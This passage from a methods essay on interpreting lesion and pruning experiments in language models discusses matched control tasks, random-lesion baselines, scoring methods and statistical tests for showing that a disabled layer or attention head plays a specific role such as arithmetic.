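| Calculate in words | The answer to two times one plus three equals is | five | 77.2 | 85.2 |
| Spell out | The spelled-out form of 2 * 1 + 3 = is | two times one plus three | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Find the first operation | The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 is | 2 * 5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

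If a lesion lowers both calculation scores but neither of the others, the model can still read the expression and has probably lost some ability to calculate. If only the score on the digit version falls, the lesion may have damaged the model's ability to handle digits.

Instead of using lesions, Kisako and colleagues looked for each task's circuit, the small set of connections that contributes most to the answer. They then tested whether one task's circuit could do another task while the remaining connections carried values from an altered prompt. The circuits for calculating in digits and in words were relatively similar, while spelling out the same expressions used a different circuit. The circuit therefore seemed to depend more on the required ability than on the symbols in the prompt. But in Llama the spelling circuit could also calculate reasonably well, so the separation wasn't complete.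 This method tests which connections are enough for a task, whereas a lesion tests which parts a model can't do without.

The spelling task is too easy to be a good control. Only the first token counts, so the model just has to name the first number, and both models score 100%. Moderate general damage could lower the calculation scores without changing the spelling score. Asking for the last number in a longer expression would make the control closer in difficulty to the calculation task.

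### Single layers removed from three models

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues come close to the matched design in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a February preprint that they later revised. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, then tested each damaged model on GSM8K problems, HumanEval+ programming tasks and summarising news articles from XSum.

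Some layers, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama, could be removed with little effect. Removing certain others caused the sharp drops in mathematics and programming mentioned earlier, and the positions of these layers differed between models and tasks. The summaries mostly changed little in quality, except when a lesion disrupted the model's writing in general.

XSum therefore works as a format test, but only a rough one. Its summaries are a single sentence, shorter than most GSM8K solutions, and the article supplies most of their content. A summary can also earn credit without giving an exact answer in a specific place.

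The experimenters also measured repetition in the outputs. Removing Qwen's layer 2 raised repetition and lowered the scores together, but the text was largely normal near the layers whose removal sharply lowered Qwen's and Llama's scores on mathematics and code. Removing Mistral's layer 24 sharply raised repetition without a corresponding loss of score. Shrestha and colleagues read these outputs and found that the model had given a valid answer and then rambled on. Under a scoring rule that takes the last number as the answer, the rambling might have lowered the model's accuracy.

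Repetition thus neither explains the drops nor reliably predicts them. Low repetition doesn't prove that the answers were readable, though.

### Arithmetic in one token

The paper's most informative experiment is a skill test. Shrestha and colleagues wrote 200 problems with one-digit numbers, such as "Question: What is (7 + 5) - 6? Answer:", and scored the first answer token. They limited the outputs to digits, so the test is in effect likelihood scoring with digits as the candidates.

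Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both accuracy and the log-probability of the correct digit. Removing the same layers had also lowered its GSM8K score. Errors couldn't build up over a long answer, and the model couldn't loop or leave out a closing phrase, so none of these explains the result. General damage is also unlikely to explain it, because the summaries survived. So at least part of the loss at these layers seems to be a real loss of arithmetic. This is a more specific conclusion than the claim by Song and colleagues that generation reveals a dependence on deep layers for reasoning.

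However, the test has its own auxiliary demand, because the model has to do both operations before its first token. In a written solution, it can write 7 + 5 = 12 and then subtract 6. The intact Llama got only about 60% of these two-operation problems right, even though it solved 79.3% of the GSM8K problems. A lesion could therefore damage the model's ability to combine two operations in one step but not its ability to do each one alone. Problems with a single operation would distinguish these abilities.

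The test also needs a control with the same form, such as "What is the last number in (7 + 5) - 6?". The answer is again one digit, but the model only has to read the expression. Recording how often each digit comes first would also help, as with option letters.

### Brackets in generated code

Programs allow a similar separation, because a computer can report why a program failed. Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time and counted unbalanced parentheses, undefined variables and other invalid syntax. Without layer 23, Qwen made many more parenthesis errors. The researchers interpret this as a loss of the ability to keep track of open brackets, which a model needs to write a program for any problem.

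In Mistral, some lesions produced malformed markers around the block of code, which can stop the scoring program from finding the code. This is a formatting error and gives little evidence about the model's programming skill.

The parenthesis errors occurred in programs the model wrote itself, so earlier mistakes could have contributed to them. The equivalent of the arithmetic test would be to give the lesioned model correct code up to the point where a bracket must close, then compare the probability of the right number of closing brackets with the probabilities of wrong numbers. A prompt that needs a closing quotation mark at the same point could serve as the control. Nobody has yet reported this test for their lesions.

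### Retraining the pruned models

Shrestha and colleagues then tried to restore the lost abilities. They removed about a quarter of the layers from each model, which lowered average accuracy on the one-token arithmetic task to 34.3%, and fine-tuned the damaged models on answers that the intact models had written. Arithmetic accuracy improved but stayed below its original level in all three models. Llama reached about 50%, compared with 60% when intact. If this test also used 200 problems, a 10-point difference is barely larger than the 95% margin of error for two independent scores. Comparing the answers question by question would be more precise.

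Written mathematics was tested in a more favourable setting. With eight of its 32 layers removed, Llama scored 0.9% on GSM8K. The intact Llama then wrote eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, and all the weights of the damaged model were retrained on them. Its accuracy rose to 51.5%, still far below the intact model's 79.3%.

Their own results show that a pruned model can score higher than that. Another Llama without eight layers, though perhaps not the same eight, reached 60.1% after lighter fine-tuning on more varied prompts. Their statement that pruning "irreversibly degrades core computational capabilities" therefore goes beyond the evidence. It also applies only to modest retraining, since they cite the developers of Minitron, a family of pruned models, as having recovered performance with training data on the scale of billions of tokens. That recovery can't show what the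 lesion spared, because a model trained for so long may have relearned the skill.

Retraining also complicates comparisons between tasks. Llama kept 87% of its GSM8K score but only 4% of its XSum score after losing two of its deepest layers and being fine-tuned. The fine-tuning may have caused the drop in the XSum score, so this result and the middle-layer lesions, which harmed mathematics and spared summaries, may not be a double dissociation. When Shrestha and colleagues removed eight layers by another method, Llama kept 7% of its XSum score after training on a public dataset's answers, and 75% after training on its own earlier answers to the same prompts. Researchers should therefore run a matched test before any retraining.

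### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Matching drops on the one-token test and GSM8K don't show how many GSM8K problems the model failed because of arithmetic, since one score can't be converted into the other. If the intact Llama's 60% accuracy on the one-token test applied to every calculation in a four-step solution, the model would solve only 13% of such problems ($0.6^4$), far below its actual GSM8K score.

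One way to measure how much of the lesion's effect comes from calculation errors is to let a program do the arithmetic. Whenever the model writes a calculation followed by an equals sign, the program inserts the correct result, and the model continues from there. Suppose this raises the intact model's accuracy from 80% to 82% and the lesioned model's from 20% to 58%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 24, so calculation errors account for about 36 of the 60 points. The rest must come from choosing the wrong operations or from the writing. Shrestha and colleagues didn't run such a test.

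*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) describes a way to examine the choice of operations. It treats a word problem as two skills, turning the question into an expression and calculating the expression's value, and tests each separately. Applied to the egg question, its subtasks would look like this:

| Subtask | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
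| Symbolic abstraction | The question with letters for the numbers | a × b − c |
| Numerical abstraction | The original question | 4 × 6 − 5 |
| Arithmetic computation | 4 × 6 − 5 | 19 |

A lesion that lowers only the last score has damaged calculation. If both abstraction scores fall and the last score doesn't, the model can still calculate but no longer works out what to calculate. The answers are short, so they require little writing, but the abstraction answers take several tokens and must still be in a recognisable format.

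### Five attention heads and school mathematics

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller lesion in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. In one run, zeroing five of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut its GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 30.1%. Zeroing one head alone cut it to 50.4%. The average score on HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU fell by only 1.1 points.

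They found the heads without testing them one at a time. For this model, they disabled about 2% of the heads at once, in 100 different combinations, and measured accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems each time. They then estimated each head's effect with a regression that assumes that the effects add up and that most of them are zero:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

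Here $M$ is the number of combinations and $y$ contains the measured accuracies. $\Phi$ shows which heads were off in each combination, $x$ contains the heads' effects, and $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on. The last term pushes small effects to zero. The lesion turns off the five heads with the most negative effects.

This procedure selects heads whose lesioning lowers the GSM8K score for any reason. A head that helps produce the phrase "The answer is" would qualify as easily as one that helps with addition. Bair and colleagues also tested the lesions on Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations with short answers, which is a reasonable test of the skill. The table gives averages over three runs, and the selected heads could differ between runs.

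| Model | GSM8K, intact (%) | GSM8K, lesioned (%) | Arithmetic, intact (%) | Arithmetic, lesioned (%) | General tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 37.8 | 85.3 | 25.1 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 24.8 | 68.3 | 14.7 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 10.1 | 51.7 | 49.7 | −1.0 |

In the two larger models, the heads seem to matter for calculation itself, and two more results for the 8-billion-parameter model support this. When Bair and colleagues selected the heads on Arithmetic instead, removing them also lowered GSM8K accuracy, by 37.2 points. That search would probably not have selected heads that only help with long answers. Earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues also found that two of the heads attend to the first and second numbers in a calculation.

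In the smallest model, the lesion cut GSM8K accuracy by more than two thirds and left Arithmetic almost unchanged. The lesioned heads may help the model to understand the problem, plan the steps or present the answer. One of the listed heads is in the last layer, which raises the same doubt as the "reasoning heads" of Qwen3-8B. All three models would have appeared to have "math heads" if GSM8K had been the only test.

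Ablating five random heads lowered the largest model's GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and didn't lower its Arithmetic score. Mean ablation of the selected heads did almost as much harm as zeroing them, so most of the harm isn't specific to zeroing.

The experiment lacks a format test. All four general tests are multiple choice, so a stable average doesn't show that the lesioned model could write a long answer. The detailed results include no programming scores for models without the mathematics heads. Asking the lesioned models, especially the smallest, to rewrite a supplied solution would show whether the lesion had only disrupted their written answers.

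### Subject, skill or answer format

Bair and colleagues found another kind of head in the two smaller Llama models. Removing it reduced accuracy to about chance on both MMLU and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They call these "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads and suspect that the heads handle the format of the questions more than their content. They found no such heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

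The table compares one such head in Llama-3.2-3B with a head from the same layer that had nearly the opposite effect.

| Test | Intact (%) | Without head 14 (%) | Without head 23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.4 | 23.7 | 60.1 |
| WMDP, biology | 64.5 | 23.4 | 63.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.4 | 46.8 | 44.7 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 69.0 | 32.9 |
| GSM8K | 65.7 | 64.4 | 62.8 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.2 | 45.4 | 11.4 |

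The MMLU and HellaSwag results form a double dissociation, so a difference in difficulty alone can't explain them. But they don't show which other difference between the tests matters. Subject matter can't easily explain why lesioning head 14 spares performance on ARC-Challenge, which, like MMLU, asks multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge.

The scoring method could explain it. Bair and colleagues took standard tests from EleutherAI's evaluation program, whose usual versions score answer letters on MMLU and WMDP but full answer texts on ARC-Challenge. Their ARC-Challenge accuracy is consistent with full-text scoring, since the intact Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.2%, whereas Shi and colleagues, who appear to have used letters, measured 82.7% for the related Llama3-8B even with a layer missing. Head 14 may therefore help the model connect options to their letters, or produce a letter at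 all.

Letter scores alone can make an important head look unnecessary. Removing head 31 of layer 1 from Llama-3.1-8B barely changed its scores on MMLU (68.0% to 67.8%) and WMDP, but lowered its GSM8K score from 78.5% to 1.3% and its ARC-Challenge score from 55.2% to 22.4%.

Three inexpensive tests could help decide what head 14 does:

| Matched task | Knowledge head | Option-to-letter head | Letter-writing head |
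|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions, scored by full answer texts | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| "Which option says blue? A. red B. blue C. green D. black" | Holds | Falls | Falls |
| "Write the letter B." | Holds | Holds | Falls |

The last two tests should let the model choose from its whole vocabulary, because comparing only the four letters would miss a fall in option mass. The correct letter should also vary, since it is B in both tests as written.

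## Combining the scores into a claim about the lesioned part

Matched tasks, output checks and different scoring methods each rule out some explanations for a drop in accuracy. An experimenter can combine them in five steps:

1. Write down the claim before scoring anything, including what the lesioned model should still be able to do. "This head does reasoning" is too vague to test. "Without this head, the model gets one-digit sums wrong but still writes readable solutions" could turn out to be false.
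2. Choose at least two scoring methods that differ in one demand. Free generation with and without a constrained final answer differs only in the format demand, whereas letter scoring and a written solution differ in length, format and the need to use labels.
3. Score the intact model, the lesion of interest and about 20 random lesions with each method, on the same questions.
4. Read a sample of outputs from all of these models, and calculate their readable-answer rates.
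5. Under each method, compare the lesion's drop with the drops from random lesions. Only then compare the methods with each other.

If a search found the lesion, the scores must come from questions the search did not use. The search selects the lesion that lowered accuracy most on its own questions, and part of that drop is due to chance.

### Why raw drops aren't comparable

A 20-point drop means different things under different scoring methods. Correcting for chance accounts for points gained by guessing, but not for ceilings and floors. Real damage may change few answers on an easy test, and there is little accuracy to lose on a very hard one.

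Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, disabled attention heads in models that had to find or count records in a long passage. Without a chain of thought, the intact models were right only 13% to 29% of the time, so no lesion could lower their accuracy much. They also lesioned the models during a chain of thought, but chose not to compare the two sets of drops because the experiments measured different outcomes on different inputs.

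To guard against floor effects, Mishra decided in advance to compare two ways of ranking heads only if removing more and more heads produced at least one score between 25% and 50% of the intact model's accuracy. If accuracy had dropped straight from nearly normal to nearly zero, both rankings would have looked equally bad.

Random lesions show how easily each score falls. When Bair and colleagues removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B, the GSM8K score fell by around 6 points, with wide variation, while the MMLU score fell by an average of 0.21 points, with a standard deviation of 0.37. A five-point drop would therefore be unremarkable on GSM8K, but on MMLU it would be about 13 standard deviations above the average drop from random lesions.

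### Choosing the random lesions

The random lesions should remove the same kind of part, in the same number and from the same layers. *Thought Anchors* (2025) shows how much this can matter. It studied "receiver heads", which focus their attention on a few sentences of a chain of thought, in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Disabling 512 of them, about a quarter of the model's heads, cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 64.1% to 27.7%. Disabling 512 other heads from the same layers cut it to 37.3%. About 27 of the 36 lost points therefore don't depend on the heads being receiver heads.

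The remaining difference of 9.6 points was statistically significant ($p = 0.02$). But the test treated the 32 problems as the sample, so it doesn't show how far accuracy would have fallen with a different random set of heads.

The conclusion can also depend on the model. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling heads with supposed roles in logic harmed Qwen3 models much more than disabling random heads. In Mistral, both kinds of lesion caused sharp drops, so the targeted drop is weak evidence about what those heads do.

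Several studies use only three to five random lesions, and some publish only the average. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* averaged the results from five random sets of heads for each lesion size. Disabling heads that responded to a prompt's abstract structure reduced the model's agreement with human answers less than disabling random heads did. Without the random lesions, the reduction might have looked like evidence that these heads were important. But an average alone doesn't show whether a targeted lesion's effect falls outside the range of effects from random lesions.

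Random lesions also provide a baseline for the outputs themselves. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroing one component of attention in the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B shortened the average output by almost 90%. Three random lesions with the same number of zeroed weights left the length unchanged. Text that short can't contain a worked solution, so scores on a test of written mathematics would have dropped sharply even if the model's arithmetic were intact.

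### A worked example

Suppose the lesioned model is the one whose score on written problems fell from 80% to 42%, mostly because its answers were unreadable. The experimenter also gives it sums with one-token answers and repeats both tests with 20 random lesions. The numbers are invented.

| | Written problems, free generation | One-token sums |
|---|---|---|
| Intact accuracy (%) | 80 | 90 |
| Accuracy with the lesion (%) | 42 | 70 |
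| Drop (points) | 38 | 20 |
| Average drop from random lesions (points) | 30 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of those drops (points) | 8 | 2 |
| Distance above the random average (standard deviations) | 1.0 | 8.5 |

The evidence that the lesioned part has a specific role comes from the one-token sums. If the drops from random lesions follow a normal distribution, a random lesion would almost never harm the score on the sums as much as this one did, but about one in six would do more harm to the score on written problems. A researcher who looked only at the raw drops might conclude instead that the part supports long reasoning, because the drop is about twice as large for written problems as for sums. A matched control task would show whether the part's specific role is arithmetic.

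The written score doesn't rule out a role for the lesioned part in longer solutions. The lesion lowered the score by 8 points more than the average random lesion did. This difference could be a real effect, but random lesions vary too much for this test to detect it.

Counting standard deviations exaggerates how unusual a lesion is when there are few random lesions, because their average and spread are only estimates. Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they compare one patient with a small control group. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person who tastes words, warns about it for groups of fewer than 50 and uses a modified t-test by Crawford and Howell. For a lesion with drop $x$ and $n$ random lesions with average drop $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

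$$t = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}$$

with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. With 20 random lesions, 1.0 becomes 0.98 and 8.5 becomes 8.3, so the correction hardly matters here. With three, it matters a great deal.

The test assumes that the random drops are roughly normally distributed. Ranking the lesions by harm avoids this assumption. If the lesion of interest were no different from the 20 random ones, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of doing the most harm. Lowering that chance to 1% would take 99 random lesions.

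To claim that the lesion affects one test more than the other, it isn't enough for one result to be significant and the other not. *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a study of people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces, sets two conditions for a dissociation. The person must be abnormal on one task, and the difference between the two tasks must also be abnormal compared with the same difference in the control group. For lesions, a simple version of the second condition is

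$$z_{\text{diff}} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the distances in the last row of the table and $r$ is the correlation between the two drops across the random lesions. With $r = 0.5$, the result is 7.5, so the lesion in the example meets both conditions. The correlation can be calculated only if every random lesion goes through both tests.

This formula again treats the control figures as exact. The Revised Standardized Difference Test is designed for small control groups, and *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* applied it to a patient with brain damage. *singcar* (Rittmo et al., 2021) provides free software for tests of this kind.

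### Chance differences between questions and between lesions

A drop can be due to the choice of questions as well as the choice of lesion. Since the intact and lesioned models answer the same questions, the experimenter can compare them question by question. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test for comparisons of this kind. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the intact model gets right and $c$ the number that only the lesioned model gets right. The statistic is

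$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Questions on which the models are both right or both wrong don't count. If the 20-point drop on the one-token sums came from 200 questions, with $b = 46$ and $c = 6$, the statistic would be $39^2/52$, or 29. When fewer than 25 answers differ, the software package *evalci* (2026) replaces this approximation with an exact calculation.

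A significant result shows that the lesion changed the model's accuracy, but not that the lesioned part is special. Most random lesions in the example would also give a significant result on the written problems.

Resampling can account for chance in the choice of both questions and random lesions. The experimenter draws questions and random lesions with replacement, recalculates every drop, and records how many standard deviations the drop from the lesion of interest lies above the average drop from random lesions. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range for that number. Mishra used a similar two-level method for his pruning results, with repeated runs in place of random lesions. Each run used new data to rank the heads, and the differences between runs contributed more to the uncertainty than the choice of test questions.

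A report should give the distance between the lesion's drop and the average random drop in standard deviations, not just in points. In the example, the average of the 20 random drops on written problems has a standard error of $8/\sqrt{20}$, or 1.8 points. The lesion's drop is 8 points above that average, which is one standard deviation but more than four standard errors, so an interval for the difference would probably exclude zero. But the lesion would still be ordinary, since many individual random lesions do more harm.

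Studies that test many parts need a further correction. Testing 32 heads under three scoring methods makes 96 comparisons, and at the 5% level about five would be significant even if no head mattered. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores, which accounts for the shared questions, and then corrects for the number of comparisons. The paper demonstrates the method on six intact language models, but it would also suit a set of lesions.

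### One head that seemed to do almost everything

An appendix by Mishra shows how misleading a huge drop in accuracy can be. In each of two DeepSeek-R1 models, a single attention head accounted for nearly all of the importance he had measured on final-answer tokens. He disabled only that head and tested each model on 500 GSM8K problems. Accuracy fell from 60.4% to 2.6% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the 7-billion-parameter model. For comparison, he disabled three random early-layer heads in each model, one at a time.

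| Model | Points lost without the chosen head | Points lost without each random head |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 57.8 | −0.4, 3.2, −4.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | 67.4 | 1.2, −1.8, 45.4 |

Lesioning one of the random heads in the larger model lowered the score by 45 points. The modified t-test gives a one-sided $p$ of about 0.11 for the larger model, so its drop of 67 points isn't statistically significant. For the smaller model, $p$ is about 0.003, but the test assumes normality, which looks doubtful when one of three random heads in the related larger model had such a large effect. If one early head in ten is that important, a random sample of three will miss all the important ones 73% of the time.

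The random head may be what Bair and colleagues call a universal head, which affects many tasks at once. They found such heads in the first two layers of all three Llama models they tested and in the first layer of two Qwen models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which is related to Mishra's larger model, removing one universal head lowered the average mathematics score by 40.5 points and the programming score by 43.5.

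Mishra draws no conclusion from his experiment because three draws are too few to describe the effects of random lesions, and because he did not separate a loss of reasoning from a collapse of format or text generation. He recommends testing 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers and reporting the share of correctly formatted answers.

### Checking what the final answer leaves out

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a related gap in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*. They scored pruned models on the final answer after a chain of thought, which doesn't directly assess the intermediate steps. A pruned model might reach the right answer through worse reasoning, or reason soundly but be marked wrong because the program doesn't extract its answer correctly. They suggest checking whether the chain is complete, whether each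 step follows from the last, what kinds of error occur and whether the number of steps has changed. They didn't have the computing budget to do this.

Their scores suggest that extraction failures were common. The program accepted an answer only if it was on the last line in the required form. After their method removed half of its weights, Llama-3-8B scored 6.9% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions where guessing should give about 50%. If all its answers were readable, the model would have to be wrong about 93% of the time to score that low. If it was guessing, the program could read only about 14% of its answers.

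Mistral's results are also hard to explain as a loss of reasoning. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 55.2% to 34.0% when an older method, Wanda, removed 10% of its weights, but was 44.7% when Wanda removed 50%. Removing more weights is unlikely to have made the model better at science, but it may have changed how often the last line of its answer had the right form.

On some tasks a program can check the working as well as the answer. Shan and colleagues trained a small model to list certain characters from a prompt and then count them. Disabling one head at the relevant positions cut the share of correct counts from 95% to 45%, while disabling each of three other heads in the same layer left it between 79% and 94%. The share of completely correct lists also fell, from 87% to 39%. Every output was still in the right format, so unreadable answers can't explain either drop. With only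 three comparison heads, it is less clear how unusual this head is.

### From result patterns to claims

In the table below, a score "falls" only if it drops by more than it does under random lesions scored the same way.

| Pattern | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Falls only in free generation, with many unreadable outputs | The lesion damaged the writing or formatting of answers; the skill may be intact | Force an answer or constrain the final line |
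| Falls only in long answers, which are still readable | Errors accumulate, or the lesion damaged planning or the use of long contexts | Repeat the same operation over different lengths |
| Falls under every method | The model lost the skill, or something that all the tests need | Run a matched task that needs the same output but not the skill |
| Falls only under likelihood scoring | The lesion changed the model's letter preferences, its link between options and labels, or how it ranks the listed wordings | Rotate the options and try the other kind of candidate |
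| Falls under no method | This lesion doesn't measurably impair these tasks | Look for ceilings and floors, then try a larger lesion |

A drop under every method is easy to overinterpret. When Bair and colleagues removed head 29 from layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics scores fell by 81 points, programming by 63 and the general multiple-choice tests by 38. The model gave every multiple-choice option an extremely low probability, often repeated one sentence of its working on GSM8K, and answered every problem on one programming test with the same function for finding prime numbers. The low option mass and the repetitive outputs suggest that the model lost something it needs for answering questions in general, which accuracy alone would not show.

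If the score doesn't drop, that is also weak evidence, because other parts may compensate. *Thought Anchors* found that disabling 128 heads didn't significantly change accuracy, whether or not they were receiver heads. It suggests that chains of thought, which sometimes exceed 10,000 tokens, give the model many chances to correct its errors.

If the patterns support a role for the part, the claim should name the kind of lesion. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a large drop after zeroing attention heads only as evidence that the model needs them "under complete removal". Replacing their outputs with an average might have caused a smaller drop. A claim for the worked example could read: "Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy on one-token sums by 20 points, compared with an average of 3 points (standard deviation 2) for 20 random sets from the same layers. The drop on written problems was within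 the range for random sets." The claim leaves out reasoning because neither test isolated it.

### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge the claim or score the outputs again:

- The exact prompts, including worked examples, answer stems and the template that marks the user's and the model's turns.
- The decoding settings: greedy decoding or sampling, temperature, repetition penalty, number precision, and the grammar if there was a constraint.
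- The token limit, separately for the chain of thought and the final answer if they differ.
- The share of outputs that reached the limit, and whether the scorer counted them as wrong or left them out.
- The readable-answer rate and the accuracy among readable answers, for the intact model and every lesion.
- The extractor's code, or the judge model and its prompt. For likelihood scoring, the candidates, the length correction and the option mass.
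- The raw outputs and the score for every question. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* released these scores for all 19 of its models, so anyone can recalculate its results without running a model.
- The control lesions: how many there were, how the experimenter drew them, which layers they came from, and the drop for each one under each scoring method.
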